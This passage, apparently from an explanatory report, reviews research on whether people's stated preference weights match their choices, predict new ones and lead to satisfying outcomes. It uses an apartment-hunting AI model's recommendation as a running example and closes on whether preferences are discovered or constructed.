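| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one criterion | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three criteria | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who described their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

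Guessing would have identified the right method 17 per cent of the time. The weights surprised decision scientists more. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

The other two studies tested whether people had simply inferred their weights and method by looking back at their choices. In these studies, 421 observers saw the choices an earlier participant had made and were paid according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants evidently knew something about how they chose that strangers did not learn from the choices alone.

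We can draw only limited conclusions about AI assistants from these experiments. About half of the people choosing homes used only one criterion, so they could report their weights correctly just by naming it. The correlations stayed high when these people were excluded, but the film choices may be closer to a difficult decision, since only 15 per cent of people relied on one criterion.

Only 40 per cent of participants used the weighted sum that an assistant's calculation assumes. For the rest, even correct weights may produce a recommendation that differs from their own choice. Suppose the apartment hunter has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 but looks only at which apartment is better on each criterion. A beats B on rent and size, which together carry 0.6, so this person chooses A. The weighted sum favors B because it also counts how much better each apartment is. It is hard to say which choice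 is right. The user may have overlooked how much shorter B's commute is, or may care less about the difference than the weights imply.

Participants also reported their weights after making 100 choices, whereas an assistant usually asks for weights first, when the user may not have compared any apartments yet. Morris and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether people know how they will choose in future. None of the personal characteristics they measured, including how introspective people said they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A user's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust their weights.

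The last limitation is that correlation measures whether two sets of weights rise and fall together but doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the apartment hunter reported weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 instead of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation would be above 0.99, but the assistant would recommend C instead of B.

This helps reconcile the result with the large gaps between rating and choosing. In the lung cancer study by Veldwijk and colleagues, Italian patients gave survival only about half as much weight when they assigned points as when they made choices. Yet the two sets of average weights correlate at about 0.97 across the five criteria. So people can know which criteria matter most to them and still understate how much more those criteria matter.

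*What You Bring to the Table*, a student thesis (Farber, 2026), reports a much weaker match between people's rankings and their choices. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine criteria, only 12.9 per cent gave the top rank to the criterion that their choices implied was most important. Picking at random would give about 11 per cent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring one person's nine weights takes many choices. With 27, the criterion that appears to matter most may often be the wrong one, and then even people who know themselves perfectly would fail to match it. Farber could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8 per cent of participants, who may have chosen haphazardly or made too few choices to reveal a strategy.

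### Predicting new choices

For a recommendation, the weights most need to predict choices that the user has not yet made. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, which describes an earlier version of the procedure that Moolla and colleagues retested, reports a small trial of this. Fifty people in Britain gave swing weights for five health problems and rated different levels of severity. The software then used each person's answers to predict three new choices between health states.

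The elicited weights correctly predicted 120 of the 150 choices (80 per cent), although 30 of the 50 people had given the swings scores that contradicted the ranking they had given moments before. The predictions were wrong 26 per cent of the time when the two options were 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, 24 per cent when they were 0.2 apart, and 10 per cent when they were 0.3 apart.

B leads A by 0.03 and C by 0.08, so both gaps are smaller than any in that trial. If the same pattern holds for apartments, the assistant should expect a user to choose A over B more than a quarter of the time, even with carefully elicited weights.

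No weights could predict every choice, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Moolla and colleagues cite a German study in which people gave the same answer to 80 per cent of repeated choices about health. If all the choices were equally hard, each person must have picked their usual favourite about 89 per cent of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. Perfect weights would then predict about 89 per cent of choices. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that predicting 80 per cent of choices is a good result.

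The people in the British trial made their choices minutes after giving their weights, in the same format and with nothing at stake. Behaviour outside a survey is harder to predict, and asking more questions can make it even harder. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) inferred people's preferences from their choices between products and between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. It then tested how well those preferences predicted related tasks and real-world measures such as credit scores. The predictions were best after as few as seven questions.

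Each answer adds information, but people also adapt to the task. For example, someone who keeps seeing the same immediate payment may learn to divide the later sum by the number of days. This is an efficient way to answer the questions, but few people manage their savings like that. Li and colleagues tracked mouse and eye movements and found that people relied more on such shortcuts as the questions went on.

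The same thing could have happened over the 100 choices in Morris and colleagues' experiments, and they acknowledge that repetition may have pushed people towards simpler strategies. By contrast, someone choosing a home to live in might use more than one criterion. Li and colleagues' finding means that an assistant's accuracy can fall if it asks a long series of similar questions, even if the user is willing to answer them all. Varying the questions might help, but their results do not establish that.

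### Satisfaction with the outcome

Weights that perfectly predict a user's choice could still lead to one the user regrets. Explaining a preference may even make regret more likely. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

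Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95 per cent took a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. About three weeks later, the researchers telephoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, planned to keep it and liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation.

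Wilson and colleagues think people who write down their reasons focus on what is easy to put into words. The students found about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, and then adopted the opinion those reasons implied. At home they stopped analysing, and their usual taste returned. The effect seemed strongest among students who had taken few art courses.

Two earlier experiments, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), had similar results. In the first, students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams had preferences further from those of expert tasters than students who did no analysis. In the second, students chose university courses, and both analysing their reasons and rating every attribute of every course moved their choices away from expert opinion. Rating attributes is closer to what an assistant asks for. But expert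 opinion is a questionable standard for someone else's taste, so Wilson and colleagues later measured satisfaction instead.

The poster experiment is small, and its explanation is open to some doubt. If people regretted the poster because analysis had changed their choice, those who still took a painting after analysis should have been as happy as the control group. They were somewhat less happy, although Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such small, self-selected groups.

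The findings may apply less to apartments than to art. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do no harm when the reasons that come to mind are the real ones, as with a can opener. Rent and commuting time are closer to that case than to judging a painting. The light in a room or the feel of a street is harder to describe, and a user who has just spent ten minutes putting a price on commuting time and floor area may give it too little weight. Viewing the apartment before signing lets the user take those impressions into account. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that attending to a feeling without explaining it does not disrupt preferences as explaining it does. After a viewing, "How did it feel to be there?" may therefore be a safer question than "Why did you like it?"

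Satisfaction is also an easy test to pass, because people tend to like something more once they have chosen it. A user who rents C may be content and never find out that B would have suited them better. A fair test would compare people who had given weights with similar people who had not, some time after a decision that affected their lives. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (2026) describes a prototype for a clinical trial in which patients would give their own weights during a consultation, for use in the decision they face there. Such a trial could show whether weights are more stable, and outcomes more satisfying, when the answers affect the person giving them.

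### What reliability means if preferences are constructed

All four tests are easier to interpret if the user had weights before anyone asked. Instability in the answers is then measurement error, which more measurements should reduce. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, it is less clear what a repeated answer confirms.

A sceptic would say that even a stable answer is weak evidence of what the user wants, because a retest usually repeats the same question and may lead people to build the same answer again, with the same bias. Someone who anchors on the assistant's figure of €600 today will probably anchor on it next month. Changing the question is a harder test, and many people's weights fail it, since they change with the method used. On this view, a weight describes how a person responded to a particular procedure, and an assistant should not call it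 what the user wants.

Unstable answers don't prove the sceptic right. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* points out that preferences may change over time whether people discover them or construct them. Someone who is still discovering what they want will also give different answers at first. The two views differ more on the effect of experience: if people discover preferences, practice should bring the results of different methods closer together, whereas if they construct them, each method may settle on its own stable answer. Brouwer and colleagues cite evidence that preferences become more stable with repeated and effortful choices, but this fits both views, because a person can also construct a preference once and reuse it.

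Under the constructive reading, the weights may be new, and the test is whether the user formed them well. In 1999 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for measuring preferences, which described common faults in how people construct values and offered guidelines for avoiding them. By that standard, an answer deserves more trust if the user saw the ranges, considered the tradeoff from more than one side and dealt with any conflicts. A retest then checks whether the preference has lasted, so a first answer that changes after careful thought is not a failure.

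The weakness of this approach is that a good process can produce more than one answer. Two careful conversations, one starting with rent and the other with size, might leave the same user with different weights, even though both meet the standard for a good process. The approach also gives considerable influence to whoever designs the questions. Finally, people may defend a preference only because they put effort into forming it.

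How an assistant should handle an unstable answer depends on whether the user has a settled preference. Suppose the amount the apartment hunter would pay for the shorter commute falls from €480 to €420 within a few days, changing the recommendation from B to A. If the user has a settled preference, a few more questions might reveal it. If not, the assistant can show both answers and the apartment each one favors, then let the user decide. C is worse than B by at least €96 a month under either answer, so the assistant can still advise against C.
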